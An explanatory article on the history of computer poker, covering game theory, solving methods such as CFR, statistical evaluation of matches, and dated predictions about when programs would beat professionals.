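# Predictions about poker AI before Libratus and Pluribus

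## Texas hold'em and what it means for a computer to beat it

Texas hold'em is the most popular form of poker, a family of card games in which players bet on hands that their opponents cannot see. Computer scientists have used poker to test their programs for more than forty years. In January 2017 a program called Libratus beat four leading professionals at the two-player game, and in July 2019 the makers of another program, Pluribus, announced that it had beaten professionals at six-player tables. Over the two decades before that, researchers, players and gamblers made many predictions about whether and when this would happen. Some were right, but many are hard to score because "beating humans at poker" can mean several different achievements, the first of which came eleven years before the last.

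### One hand, from the deal to the showdown

Before any cards are dealt, two players must put chips into the pot, which goes to the winner of the hand. These forced bets are called the small blind and the big blind, and the big blind is normally twice the small one. The blinds and the position of dealer move round the table from hand to hand. Each player gets two private cards, face down, and the first round of betting begins. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand and any chips they have already put in the pot), call (match the bet) or raise it. A player facing no bet can check (pass without betting).

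After the first round of betting, the dealer turns three shared cards face up, and the players bet again. A third round of betting follows the fourth shared card, and the last round follows the fifth. If two or more players remain, they show their cards. Whoever can make the best five-card hand from their own two cards and the five shared ones wins the pot.

A player can also win without showing any cards if everyone else folds, so a player with poor cards can win by betting as if they were good. This is called bluffing, and an example shows why it is hard to do well. Suppose Anna and Ben reach the last round with 1,200 chips in the pot. Anna needed a fifth spade that never came, so her hand will lose any showdown. She bets 1,200. If Ben folds she gains 1,200, and if he calls she loses 1,200, so the bluff makes money if he folds more than half the time. Ben holds a middling pair, which beats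 a bluff and loses to any good hand Anna would bet. Calling costs him 1,200 and may win him 2,400, so he should call if she is bluffing more than one time in three.

Neither player can work out the right play from the cards alone, because each lacks something the other knows. Researchers call this hidden information, which chess doesn't have. Anna can't solve the problem by betting only when she has the best possible hand, because her opponents would learn to fold every time she bet, as Brown and Sandholm point out in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019).

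Texas hold'em has two main betting versions. In limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of each bet and cap the number of raises. In no-limit hold'em, a player can bet any amount up to all their chips. A game between two players is called "heads-up", while six-player no-limit is the format people play most. The choice of bet sizes gives no-limit far more decision points for a computer to handle. A decision point is a situation as the player to act sees it, with their own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) counts about 319 trillion (3.19 × 10¹⁴) decision points in heads-up limit. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) puts heads-up no-limit above 10¹⁶⁰, comparable in size to Go.

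### Nash equilibrium

Most of the strong poker programs in this history aim at a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own. Rock-paper-scissors has a simple one, in which both players choose rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability. Every strategy breaks even on average against this random play. If one player threw rock half the time, the other could profit by throwing more paper, so those strategies would not be an equilibrium.

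Anna and Ben's last round also has an equilibrium. If exactly a third of Anna's bets are bluffs, Ben does equally well by calling or folding. If Ben calls exactly half the time, Anna's bluffs break even, so she does equally well by bluffing or giving up. At these frequencies, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Equilibrium play in poker involves many such proportions, so a program that plays this way has to randomise.

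A player who follows an equilibrium strategy in heads-up hold'em will at least break even on average, whatever the opponent does. The game has two players and is zero-sum, meaning that every chip one player wins the other loses. Suppose the dealer wins an average of *v* per hand when both players follow equilibrium strategies. If only the opponent switches to another strategy, the opponent cannot gain, by the definition of equilibrium, so the first player cannot end up worse off. The first player therefore averages at least *v* as dealer and at least −*v* in the other seat. Because the players swap seats every hand, the first player's average over time is at least zero.

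Swapping the deal matters because the dealer has an advantage. Bowling and colleagues proved that in heads-up limit this advantage is between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so a perfect player who never dealt would steadily lose to another perfect player. The number of players also matters, because at a table of three an opponent can change strategy in a way that gains them nothing but still shifts chips from the equilibrium player to the third player.

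An equilibrium strategy guarantees only that a player won't lose on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player just breaks even on average, even against someone who always throws rock. In poker, an equilibrium player can win because people make mistakes that lose chips directly. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. Bluffing somewhat too often, with hands that an equilibrium strategy sometimes bluffs, loses nothing against an equilibrium opponent, though an opponent who noticed could exploit it. Choosing an action that the equilibrium never uses can lose money immediately, and such mistakes are hard to avoid in a game this complicated. An equilibrium program can therefore beat professionals without studying them. According to *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on programs that learn to exploit weak play, it gives up extra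 profit against opponents who stray from equilibrium.

### Four targets

Researchers call a game solved when they have computed a strategy at, or negligibly far from, a Nash equilibrium. They measure the distance by exploitability, the average amount per hand that the strategy would lose to a perfect counter-strategy. Bowling and colleagues counted an exploitability below one thousandth of a big blind per hand as negligible. They chose this threshold because someone who used the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years (about 61 million hands) still could not reliably tell a strategy below it from an exact solution. The program Cepheus met this standard, with an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths.

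Beating the best humans requires much less. The program Polaris defeated professionals at heads-up limit in 2008, yet the same group later measured its exploitability at about 235 thousandths of a big blind per hand, nearly a third of what a player would lose by folding every hand. To exploit its flaws, a human opponent had to find them during the match.

So the predictions concern at least four separate events:

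| Target | Reached | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Beating professionals at heads-up limit | 2008 | Polaris |
| Solving heads-up limit | 2015 | Cepheus |
| Beating professionals at heads-up no-limit | 2017 | Libratus |
| Beating professionals at six-player no-limit | 2019 | Pluribus |

*Man vs. Machine*, a 2026 retrospective in the poker magazine *Card Player*, lists the same four in the same order. The evidence is weakest for the 2008 date, when Polaris won three matches, lost two and tied one, according to *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch* (Harris, 2008). The evidence for the 2017 date is stronger. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm) reports that Libratus beat four specialists over 120,000 hands, and in March of the same year Moravčík and colleagues published a separate win by their program DeepStack over professionals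 in a study of 44,000 hands.

The prediction that nobody would ever solve full-scale poker and the prediction that professionals would stay ahead of the machines for another decade concern different rows of this table. A forecast can be wrong for one row and right for another.

### Win rates, and how luck hides them

Poker researchers state results in big blinds so that they can compare games played at different stakes. One mbb/game is a thousandth of a big blind won per hand. Players more often use bb/100, the number of big blinds won per 100 hands, and 1 bb/100 equals 10 mbb/game. With a big blind of 100 chips, for example, a player who wins an average of 5 chips a hand is winning 50 mbb/game, or 5 bb/100.

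Bowling and colleagues cite 50 mbb/game as a common benchmark for what a professional hopes to win from a weaker opponent, and Provost and colleagues put strong professionals at around 5 bb/100, which is the same rate. Poker players typically regard 100 mbb/game as immense, according to Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. Folding every hand of a heads-up game loses 750 mbb/game, the average of the half big blind posted in one seat and the full big blind posted in the other.

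The swings on a single hand are much larger than any of these. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports a standard deviation of about 26 chips per hand in simulated heads-up no-limit games with a big blind of 2 chips. That is 13 big blinds, or 13,000 mbb, while a player's edge is perhaps 50 mbb. The standard error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of hands. After 10,000 hands it is still 130 mbb/game, and a player with a true edge of 50 would be behind about 35% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 25 mbb/game, half the edge, takes about 270,000 hands.

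Limit hold'em has a smaller standard deviation, about 5 big blinds, so the same precision takes about 40,000 hands. This fits the estimate in *Poker*, Kendall and Schaeffer's overview for the International Computer Games Association, that finding the better player may take many tens of thousands of hands. People take a long time to play that many hands, though. The Libratus match took four professionals 20 days, playing from morning to evening, and at that pace 270,000 hands would have taken 45 days.

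Researchers therefore use variance reduction, or methods that remove some of the luck from a result. The simplest is the mirrored deal, also known as duplicate poker. Two humans play the program at the same time at separate tables. Each human holds the cards that the program holds at the other table, and the shared cards are the same at both. The organisers then add the two results together.

One session of the 2008 Polaris match shows how much this can matter. Mark Newhouse finished 500 hands ahead by $251,500, or about 500 mbb/game with a big blind of $1,000. On its own, that result would suggest he had beaten the program decisively. But IJay Palansky, playing the other side of the same deals, lost $307,500. Most of Newhouse's winnings came from the cards he was dealt, and the program won the session by $56,000, or 56 mbb/game over the 1,000 hands.

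Mirroring accounts only for the cards. Two people holding the same hand will bet it differently, after which the tables diverge, and a program that randomises may happen to bluff at a good moment at one of them. AIVAT, which Burch and colleagues introduced, goes further. It starts from a rough estimate of what every situation is worth. Each time a card is dealt, it compares the value of the situation after that card with the average over all the cards that could have been dealt, and subtracts the difference from the result. If the program stood to win 200 chips on average before the last card and 900 after it, AIVAT takes 700 off the program's score.

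It applies the same correction to the program's own random choices, since the researchers know the probability of each one. It also averages over all the private hands the program could have held while betting as it did, because the human could not see those cards and would have acted the same way against any of them.

Burch and colleagues proved that AIVAT favours neither side, because its corrections for good and bad luck cancel out in the long run. This holds even if the estimates of value are poor, though AIVAT then removes less luck. In their simulations, the standard deviation fell from about 26 chips to about 8. That cuts the number of hands required by a factor of ten, from the 270,000 above to about 26,000.

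The correction can reverse the apparent winner. When Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time, it lost 70 mbb/game, with a standard error of 88. After AIVAT, the result was a gain of 48, with a standard error of 25. A sceptic might reasonably dislike a result that changes sign after a statistical correction, and Kim and Sandholm showed that the method can be abused. By choosing the estimates of value after seeing the hands, they could make all 14 participants in that experiment, including Pluribus, appear to win more than 2,000 mbb/game, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. Fixing the estimates before looking at the data prevents this. They know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, and they say the Pluribus result was correct. Sandholm helped build Pluribus, so he had a stake in that result, but Burch and colleagues had proved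 the method unbiased before Pluribus played.

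## Theoretical reasons given for why poker would resist computers

In the 1990s nobody had a strong poker program, so people based their predictions on their ideas about poker. They argued that the game was too large to compute, that hidden information ruled out the methods that worked in chess, that bluffing took human cunning, and that good players win by reading their opponents.

### Size

In the mid-1990s the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer built Gala, a system that computed an equilibrium strategy for a two-player game from its rules. Gala could solve toy versions of poker, such as one with a three-card deck, but in 1997 Koller and Pfeffer wrote of solving "huge games such as full-scale poker" that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so" (quoted in Pena, 1999).

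An older way to solve a game began by listing each player's complete plans, where a plan fixes one action for every decision point. A table then showed how each plan did against each of the opponent's, and standard methods could find an equilibrium from the table. This list could be extremely long. A player with six decision points and two actions at each has 2⁶ = 64 plans. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, has 288 decision points and, according to Bowling and colleagues, more than 10⁸⁶ plans.

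In 1994 Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel found a method that avoids listing every strategy. It uses the sequences of actions open to a player, whose number grows only in proportion to the size of the game tree, the branching diagram of everything that can happen in a game. Koller and Pfeffer, in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, built this method into Gala and found that its running time grew as a small power of the tree's size.

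The obstacle was now the size of the game tree. By 1997 Koller and Pfeffer had an efficient method that could solve games whose trees had tens of thousands of nodes, or branching points. The tree for five-card draw, a form of poker in which players can exchange cards, has more than 10²⁵ nodes, roughly 10²⁰ times as many as their method could handle.

In *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, Johanson (2013) calculated the exact number of decision points in hold'em. On the last round of heads-up limit, a player can see about 56 billion combinations of private and shared cards, and 5,670 betting sequences lead to a decision. Multiplying the two gives 3.186 × 10¹⁴ decision points, and the three earlier rounds bring the total to 3.194 × 10¹⁴. No-limit has the same cards but far more betting sequences, and the version played in the Annual Computer Poker Competition has 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹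 decision points. Johanson estimated that a standard solving program would need 523 terabytes of memory for limit and about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes) for no-limit.

The no-limit figure exaggerates the difficulty, however. In the competition's game, the blinds were $50 and $100 and each player started a hand with $20,000, or 200 big blinds. The 2009 competition used blinds of $1 and $2 and stacks of $400, which is also 200 big blinds. Most players would call these the same game, yet the 2009 version has only 1.4 × 10⁴⁸ decision points, fewer by a factor of more than 10¹¹³. Bets are in whole dollars, so a player with $20,000 has many more bet sizes to choose from than a player with $400. Johanson doubted that a program would gain much by distinguishing between bets of $99, $100 and $101.

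Abstraction shrinks a game by treating similar situations as identical. Billings, Burch and colleagues applied it to heads-up limit poker in *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker* (2003). They reduced the cap on betting from four bets a round to three, which hardly changed the best play, whereas a cap of two changed it radically. They also sorted hands into six or seven buckets. Most buckets held hands of similar strength, and one held weak hands with a good chance of improving, such as four cards of the same suit.

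Instead of the cards themselves, the small game records only which bucket each player's hand is in and how likely the next shared card is to move that hand to another bucket. Billings and colleagues solved this game, and their program played real poker by finding the bucket its hand was in and following the solution for that bucket. Together, their shortcuts made the game 100 billion times smaller. They called the result "pseudo-optimal" because a good strategy for the small game was not guaranteed to be good in real poker.

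The other advance was counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, which Martin Zinkevich, Michael Johanson, Michael Bowling and Carmelo Piccione introduced in 2007. A program using CFR plays against a copy of itself. For every action at every decision point, it keeps a running total, called the action's regret, of how much better it would have done by choosing that action.

Suppose that at one decision point the program can fold, call or raise, and begins by choosing each a third of the time. Against its copy's current play, folding is worth −1 chip, calling +2 and raising −4, so its mixture is worth −1 on average. The regrets are therefore 0 for folding, +3 for calling and −3 for raising. The program then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so here it always calls.

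The copy has been learning too, and now bluffs less. Calling is now worth −3, folding −1 and raising −5. Since the program was calling every time, it adds 2 to the regret for folding, 0 for calling and −2 for raising. The totals are now 2, 3 and −5, so next time it folds 40% of the time and calls 60%. The program's choices may swing back and forth over many rounds, but in any two-player zero-sum game their average approaches a Nash equilibrium.

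The regret at each decision point is called "counterfactual" because the program multiplies it by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play would lead there if the program itself were playing to reach that point. With this weighting, keeping regret low at every decision point is enough to keep it low for the whole strategy, so the program can improve each point separately without listing complete plans.

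CFR also needs much less memory than the method in Gala. Its memory use grows in proportion to the number of decision points, while the earlier method's grows with the square of that number. In 2005 Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm used the earlier method to solve a simplified poker game with 3.9 million decision points. By 2012 researchers had used CFR on a game with 38 billion. Heads-up limit has 13.8 trillion, counting hands that differ only in their suits as the same hand. Bowling and colleagues solved it in 2015 with a faster variant of CFR and heavy data compression.

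If heads-up limit counts as "full-scale poker", the 1997 claim failed after 18 years. Bowling and colleagues thought heads-up limit counted, and quoted the claim when they announced their solution. But heads-up limit has about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible states, far fewer than the 10²⁵ nodes in Koller and Pfeffer's example game.

The claim still stands for heads-up no-limit. Bowling made the same prediction in January 2015, telling Inside Science's *Programmers Take On Texas Hold 'em, And Win* (2015) that no-limit would probably never be solved. By late 2026 nobody had announced a solution. The strongest program available to researchers is GTO Wizard AI, which *PokerSkill* (2026) treats as the state of the art. Provost and colleagues, who built it, describe its strategy as an approximation of equilibrium with "close to zero exploitability". Their evidence for its strength is that it beat the program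 Slumbot by 19.4 bb/100 in a match, which is weak evidence about exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, showed how weak no-limit poker programs were at the time. They wrote a simple opponent that knew the strategy of the program it was facing. Each time the program acted, this opponent updated the probability of each of the 1,326 hands the program might hold, then chose the bet that would win the most on average if nobody bet again. A perfect opponent would do at least as well, so the simple opponent's winnings set a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

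Lisý and Bowling's simple opponent won more than 3,180 mbb/game from each of the competition programs they tested, over four times what those programs would have lost by folding every hand. Two of the programs had taken second and third place in the 2016 competition, where fewer than 24 mbb/game separated the top three in their matches. Most of the loss came from sorting cards into buckets, but sorting bets also caused large losses. Lisý and Bowling tested another program that distinguished every hand but modeled only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all its chips. A perfect opponent limited to those two sizes could win 90 mbb/game from it, while their simple opponent won 2,403 using 56 sizes.

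They concluded that getting close to equilibrium in no-limit would take a "substantial paradigm shift". The programs that beat no-limit professionals that winter did work differently, using real-time search. But a program can win without solving the game, as Polaris had shown in 2008, and Koller and Pfeffer had written only about solving. Darse Billings and his colleagues at the University of Alberta already understood this in 1998, when they quoted Koller and Pfeffer's claim in *Poker as a Testbed for Machine Intelligence Research*, a paper about their plan to build a program that could beat the best human players.

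### Hidden information

Chess programs choose moves by tracing the possible moves some distance ahead, scoring the positions they reach, and working backwards on the assumption that each side will choose its best move. Koller and Pfeffer pointed out in 1995 that this approach, known as lookahead, had succeeded in chess, checkers, backgammon and other games where both players can see everything. There were far fewer successful programs for poker or bridge, which they said was no accident. In a 1998 paper on poker, Billings and colleagues called the search methods of chess "not helpful here".

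*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) illustrates the problem with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets two points instead of one whenever either player chooses scissors. The players move in turn, but the second player doesn't see the first player's choice. At equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

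Suppose a program moves first and looks one move ahead. It needs a score for each of the three positions it could reach, and takes the value of each when the opponent plays the equilibrium:

- After rock, it loses one point to paper 40% of the time and wins two from scissors 20% of the time, which averages zero.
- After paper, it wins one point from rock 40% of the time and loses two to scissors 20% of the time, which also averages zero.
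- After scissors, it loses two points to rock 40% of the time and wins two from paper 40% of the time, which is zero again.

All three scores are correctly zero, but the program can't work out from them that it should play the moves in the proportions 40, 40 and 20. It may as well choose rock every time, and an opponent who notices will switch to paper and win a point every round.

In chess, a position's value does not depend on how the players reached it. In this version of rock-paper-scissors, the position after rock is worth zero to the first player if they choose rock 40% of the time, and minus one if they always choose it, because the opponent's best reply depends on how often the first player chooses rock. A program that scores positions to find its strategy would therefore need to know that strategy before it could score them.

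The same thing happens in poker. In the earlier example, Anna bets 1,200 chips into a pot of 1,200 with a hand that cannot win a showdown. If a quarter of her bets here are bluffs, Ben should always fold, and her bluff gains 1,200. If half of them are bluffs, Ben should always call, and the same bluff loses 1,200. The value of the bet depends on what Anna would have done with hands she doesn't hold.

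Language models were still making this mistake in March 2026, when Provost and colleagues tested several of them at heads-up no-limit. The models tended to look for the best play with the hand they had, without considering all the hands they might hold in that situation. GPT-5.3, which lost the least to GTO Wizard AI, re-raised before the first shared cards were dealt only with its very best hands and called with nearly everything else. An opponent who noticed this could fold to every re-raise unless they also had a very strong hand.

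Hidden information slowed progress in poker. Heads-up limit has fewer possible states than checkers, but Bowling and colleagues point out that the first meaningful computer win over poker professionals came 17 years after the program Chinook first won a game against the world checkers champion. Koller and Pfeffer were right that chess methods would not carry over to poker unchanged, and they proposed an alternative in the same paper.

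The Inside Science article of January 2015 went further, telling readers that lookahead would not solve the problems of games like poker. Within two years, DeepStack was using a form of lookahead against professionals. It fixed the scoring problem by evaluating each situation according to the probabilities of all the hands each player might hold, but this required a lot of computation. Training DeepStack took more than a million core hours, where a core hour is one processor core working for an hour.

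Brown and colleagues found a repair that takes less computation. When their program reaches the end of its lookahead, it lets the imagined opponent choose among several ways of playing the rest of the hand. The opponent must make the same choice in all situations that look the same to them. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, the opponent could choose always-rock, always-paper or always-scissors without knowing the program's move. If the program always chose rock, the imagined opponent would choose always-paper. The only mixture that protects the program against all three is 40 percent rock, 40 percent paper and 20 percent scissors.

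They proved that with enough such choices the method finds an equilibrium. In practice they needed only a few, using ten on the first round of betting and four on the second. Their program beat two earlier leading programs while running on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

### Bluffing

The idea that bluffing is a human art has no single author, but it shaped some early work. Nicolas Findler spent twenty years, on and off, on a five-card draw program that tried to imitate how people think. Billings and colleagues judged that the simplifications in this approach deprived the research of many of its potential benefits. John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, also thought of bluffing as part of ordinary human life. Jacob Bronowski recalled him saying that real life, unlike chess, "consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception". But von Neumann concluded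 that mathematics should deal with bluffing, and he and Émile Borel both worked on poker to find a mathematical reason to bluff.

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a poker game small enough to solve by hand. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put a dollar in the pot and get one card. The first player can bet another dollar or pass. If the first player bets, the second can call or fold. If the first player passes, the second can pass or bet. If the second player then bets, the first must call or fold. If both players pass or one calls a bet, the higher card wins.

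Some choices are obvious. Nobody should call with the jack, which cannot win, or fold the king, which cannot lose. The interesting question is whether to bet with the jack. Here is one equilibrium:

| Card | First player | Second player after a bet | Second player after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets 1/3 of the time; otherwise passes, then folds to a bet | Folds | Bets 1/3 of the time |
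| Queen | Passes, then calls a bet 2/3 of the time | Calls 1/3 of the time | Passes |
| King | Always bets | Calls | Always bets |

Both players bluff with the worst card, the jack, in proportions that can be calculated. Suppose the first player passes with the queen and the second player bets. Folding loses the first player one dollar. Calling wins two dollars against a jack and loses two against a king. If a quarter of the second player's bets are with the jack, calling loses an average of one dollar (¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1), the same as folding. The second player is equally likely to hold the jack or the king and always bets the king, so betting the jack one time in three makes a quarter of the bets bluffs.

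The proportion of the time that the first player calls works the same way. In this equilibrium the first player always bets the king, so if they pass, a second player with the jack knows they have the queen. The second player loses a dollar by passing. By betting, they win a dollar if the first player folds and lose two if the first player calls. If the first player calls two times in three, betting also loses an average of one dollar (⅓ × 1 − ⅔ × 2 = −1), so the second player gains nothing by bluffing more or less often.

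With these strategies, the second player wins an average of one eighteenth of a dollar per hand because they act last. If the second player stops bluffing with the jack and changes nothing else, the first player can safely fold the queen to every bet and win an average of one eighteenth of a dollar per hand instead. If the second player bluffs with every jack, the first player can call with every queen, pass with the king as a trap, and win an average of one sixth of a dollar per hand. The first player has other equilibrium strategies, including one that never bluffs, but the second player has only this one.

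A general formula covers the last round of any poker game where the caller can beat a bluff but nothing else. Let the pot be P and the bet B, and let x be the share of bets that are bluffs. Calling wins the pot and the bet, P + B, with probability x, and loses B with probability 1 − x. The caller is indifferent when

x(P + B) = (1 − x)B, which gives x = B / (P + 2B).

In Kuhn's game the pot is 2 and the bet is 1, or half the pot, so the share is 1/4. A bet the size of the pot, like Anna's, gives 1/3, and a bet of twice the pot gives 2/5, so a player who makes larger bets should also bluff more often. The share stays below one half for any bet size.

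The formula gives the number of bluffs but not which hands to bluff with, and players might expect experience to matter more in that choice. Billings and colleagues found in 2003 that the choice could be computed too. When they gave their program a separate bucket for weak hands that might improve, the solution took most of its bluffs from that bucket. Poker writers already recommended bluffing with such hands and called the play a semi-bluff, because the hand can still win if someone calls.

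The formula also assumes that the opponent will exploit a player who bluffs too often or too rarely. Against someone who folds too often, the most profitable share of bluffs is much higher, and against someone who always calls it is zero. Billings and colleagues made this objection in 1998, accepting that game theory could calculate an optimal frequency but thinking that in practice a player had to predict whether a particular opponent would call.

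### Reading the opponent

Opponent modelling, which means working out how a particular opponent plays, was central to Billings's case. In a 1998 paper, his group called it "essential to success" in poker. Billings, Davidson and colleagues repeated the point in *The Challenge of Poker* (2002), and Billings still held in 2007 that a program must understand how its opponent plays.

The argument starts with how a player decides whether to call a bet. Suppose the pot contains $100 after an opponent bets $20, and you have a 20% chance of holding the better hand. Calling loses $20 four times out of five and wins $100 once, for an average profit of $4 per hand. If the pot held only $60, calling would lose an average of $4. This is easy to calculate once you know the 20%, but that figure depends on which hands the opponent would bet.

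Counting the hands an opponent could hold is only a starting point for estimating whether you are ahead. If you hold an ace and a queen, and the shared cards are a three, a four and a jack, you are ahead of 628 of the 1,081 possible hands, behind 444 and tied with 9. Counting ties as half, your hand is better than a random one about 58.5% of the time. But opponents' hands aren't random. Most players would have folded a jack and a four before the first shared cards came, and a raise makes strong hands more likely. To get the probability right, Billings and colleagues wanted to weight the possible hands separately for each opponent and adjust the weights based on how that opponent played. Their program Poki, described in 2002, used statistical models of this kind to adapt to each player.

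Koller and Pfeffer had already made the opposing argument in 1995. In a heads-up game, an equilibrium strategy's guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the strategy, so a program playing one doesn't need to know who it is facing.

Kuhn's game shows how a program can play without knowing how often its opponent bluffs. If the second player holds the queen and calls a bet a third of the time, the opponent gains nothing by bluffing with the jack more or less often. If the opponent never bluffs, the calls lose to kings, but the opponent also gives up the pots it would have won by making the queen fold, and the two effects cancel.

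The best early evidence for this reply came from Billings's own group. In 2003 Billings and colleagues reported that strong players easily exploited Poki's weaknesses, especially in heads-up games. Their new programs, which approximated an equilibrium and did not study their opponents, could beat very strong players and compete with world-class ones. Brown and Sandholm say that every superhuman program in checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker came from trying to approximate an equilibrium, rather than from detecting an opponent's weaknesses. Pluribus played six-player poker, where an equilibrium no longer protects a player, but it too used a strategy that did not adapt to its opponents.

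Bowling and colleagues measured how much such a strategy wins from people by putting Cepheus, the program that solved heads-up limit, on a public website. It won about 170 mbb/game over more than 3.5 million hands. Many visitors were surely weak players, so the researchers took the 821 who had played at least 500 hands and ranked them by their results in half of their hands. They measured the program's winnings in the other half, so that a lucky run could not affect both the ranking and the result. Cepheus won 225 mbb/game from the bottom fifth and 87 from the top fifth. The best visitors were not necessarily professionals, but 87 is well above the 50 that a professional hopes to win from a weaker player.

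Billings was right that an equilibrium program wins less than it could against opponents who make mistakes. If half of Anna's pot-sized bets are bluffs, Ben wins an average of 600 chips per bet by always calling, and 300 by calling half the time, as the equilibrium prescribes. But if Anna notices and stops bluffing, he loses 1,200 chips on every call. Brown and Sandholm add that, except in small games, existing methods of exploiting opponents need far more hands than a person does to spot a weakness.

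Researchers are still working on the trade-off between profiting from an opponent's mistakes and playing safely. *StratFormer* (2026) and *AlphaExploitem* both describe programs that try to exploit those mistakes, and *StratFormer* measures how much safety the program gives up to do so. GTO Wizard AI does not model its opponents.

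## Dated forecasts by researchers, 1995 to 2015

Koller and Pfeffer put no date on their doubts about full-scale poker, and few of the people building poker programs gave dates either. They had little research to base a date on. In his 1995 survey, *Computer Poker*, Billings found that academics had done very little work on the game. Most of their work on games with hidden information was on bridge, and bridge programs were still very weak.

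### Early forecasts

In July 1998 Jonathan Schaeffer, who led Alberta's games group and had built Chinook, told Peterson (1998), in *Playing Your Cards Right*, that he would love to say the group's poker program would face some of the best players in a year, "but that remains to be seen". The program, Loki, won consistently on the internet against people who were not playing for money. But it bet every time it had a strong hand, and good players notice such patterns quickly. Schaeffer also had to find someone to cover its losses if it played for money.

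In 2005 the professional Phil Laak decisively beat Vexbot, an Alberta program, according to McManus (2008) in *LH and AI*. That September, Kushner (2005) wrote in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're a Bot* that a contest between Schaeffer's program and world champions was "a few years off". This was a good estimate if heads-up limit professionals count as world champions, since the group's next program played two of them in 2007 and beat a team of them in 2008.

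Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, who later built Libratus with Noam Brown, started working on poker at about the same time. He told Eadicicco (2017), in *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer*, that he had never imagined a computer beating the best players, "at least not in my lifetime". If he remembered correctly, one of the people best placed to judge was wrong by decades. But he was recalling this just after Libratus won, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast written down in 2005.

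Other predictions from the period had no date. In 2006 Billings said that programs would eventually play better than every human (Wright, *Poker Robots?*, 2006). Chris Ferguson, a former world champion with a doctorate from UCLA, thought that programs would already have won if poker had received a tenth of the resources spent on chess. Nobody can test that directly, but progress did speed up once more people worked on the problem. The Annual Computer Poker Competition began in 2006, and dozens of research groups and hobbyists took up heads-up limit.

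The best-known sceptic was another champion, Doyle Brunson. In 1979 he said that a computer might play "fair-to-middling poker", but that none could ever face a table full of strangers and make highly profitable decisions based on psychology. His claim was about a full table, so the two-player matches did not test it. Pluribus's games in 2019 did, although Pluribus played online and used no psychology.

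### "Within a decade"

On 21 July 2007, two days before Polaris first played professionals, the Associated Press reported that computers "are expected to surpass even the best human poker players within a decade" (Crenson 2007, *Cards Sharks to Battle Computer at Poker*). Crenson was writing about a heads-up limit match, but he did not say who expected this or at which kind of poker.

His forecast was right for two-player poker but not for games with more players. Polaris beat professionals at heads-up limit after one year. Libratus beat them at heads-up no-limit, which researchers had only begun to work on in 2007, in January 2017, six months before the decade ended. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit two years too late.

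The reasoning in the article was less accurate. Crenson reported that programs based on game theory could usually match world-class players but not win by much, and that winning more would require observing opponents and adapting to them. Polaris gained that ability for its 2008 rematch, but Libratus won by a large margin without it. Sandholm told Eadicicco that the team had stopped trying to exploit opponents and had instead used their play to find weaknesses in the program's own strategy.

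### Polaris against professionals

Laak had already played an earlier Alberta program and estimated his edge over it at only 5 percent. He thought he would have lost if the researchers had not let him read its code and practise against it. His partner against Polaris in July 2007 was Ali Eslami, who played high-stakes cash games. Both were strong and mathematically skilled, but *In Poker Match Against a Machine, Humans Are Better Bluffers* (Markoff, 2007) noted that they were not the best players in the world.

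They played heads-up limit in Vancouver with a big blind of $10. The match had four sessions of 500 mirrored deals, with the two men in separate rooms. A difference of less than 25 big blinds counted as a draw. The organisers threw out a few hands because of technical faults and one because Laak had clicked the wrong button, which left 3,990. The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* gives the scores:

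| Session | Laak | Eslami | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$465 | +$395 | −$70 | Draw |
| 2 | +$1,570 | −$2,495 | −$925 | Polaris |
| 3 | +$1,455 | −$635 | +$820 | Humans |
| 4 | +$110 | +$460 | +$570 | Humans |
| Total | +$2,670 | −$2,275 | +$395 | Humans |

Polaris was several programs. In the first and last sessions the researchers used "Mr. Pink", which played close to an equilibrium. In the second they used "Agent Orange", which Laak compared to a "crazed, cocaine-driven maniac with an ax". Laak said its makers had set it to treat every pot as 7 percent bigger than it was (Boyle 2007, *Humans Beat Poker Bot ... Barely*). If a call costs $20 and the pot holds $100, calling is profitable for a player who wins more than 16.7% of the time. With $107 in the pot the figure drops to 15.7%, so a program that overestimates the pot will fold less often.

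In the third session, a "coach" program switched among three versions of Polaris depending on how each was doing. This failed, and Schaeffer blamed his own team, telling The Christian Science Monitor (*Computers master the game board*) that the learning code had not worked. He expected Polaris to be much stronger in six months.

The humans won the match by 39.5 big blinds, about 10 mbb/game. Session results varied widely, giving a standard error of around 40 mbb/game, so the match could not show who was better. The organisers said one or two hands could account for the whole margin, and their later analysis suggested that Polaris may have made slightly better decisions. Laak said the bots were "closing in". He said of heads-up limit, "If it's not done, it's so close to done it's not even funny."

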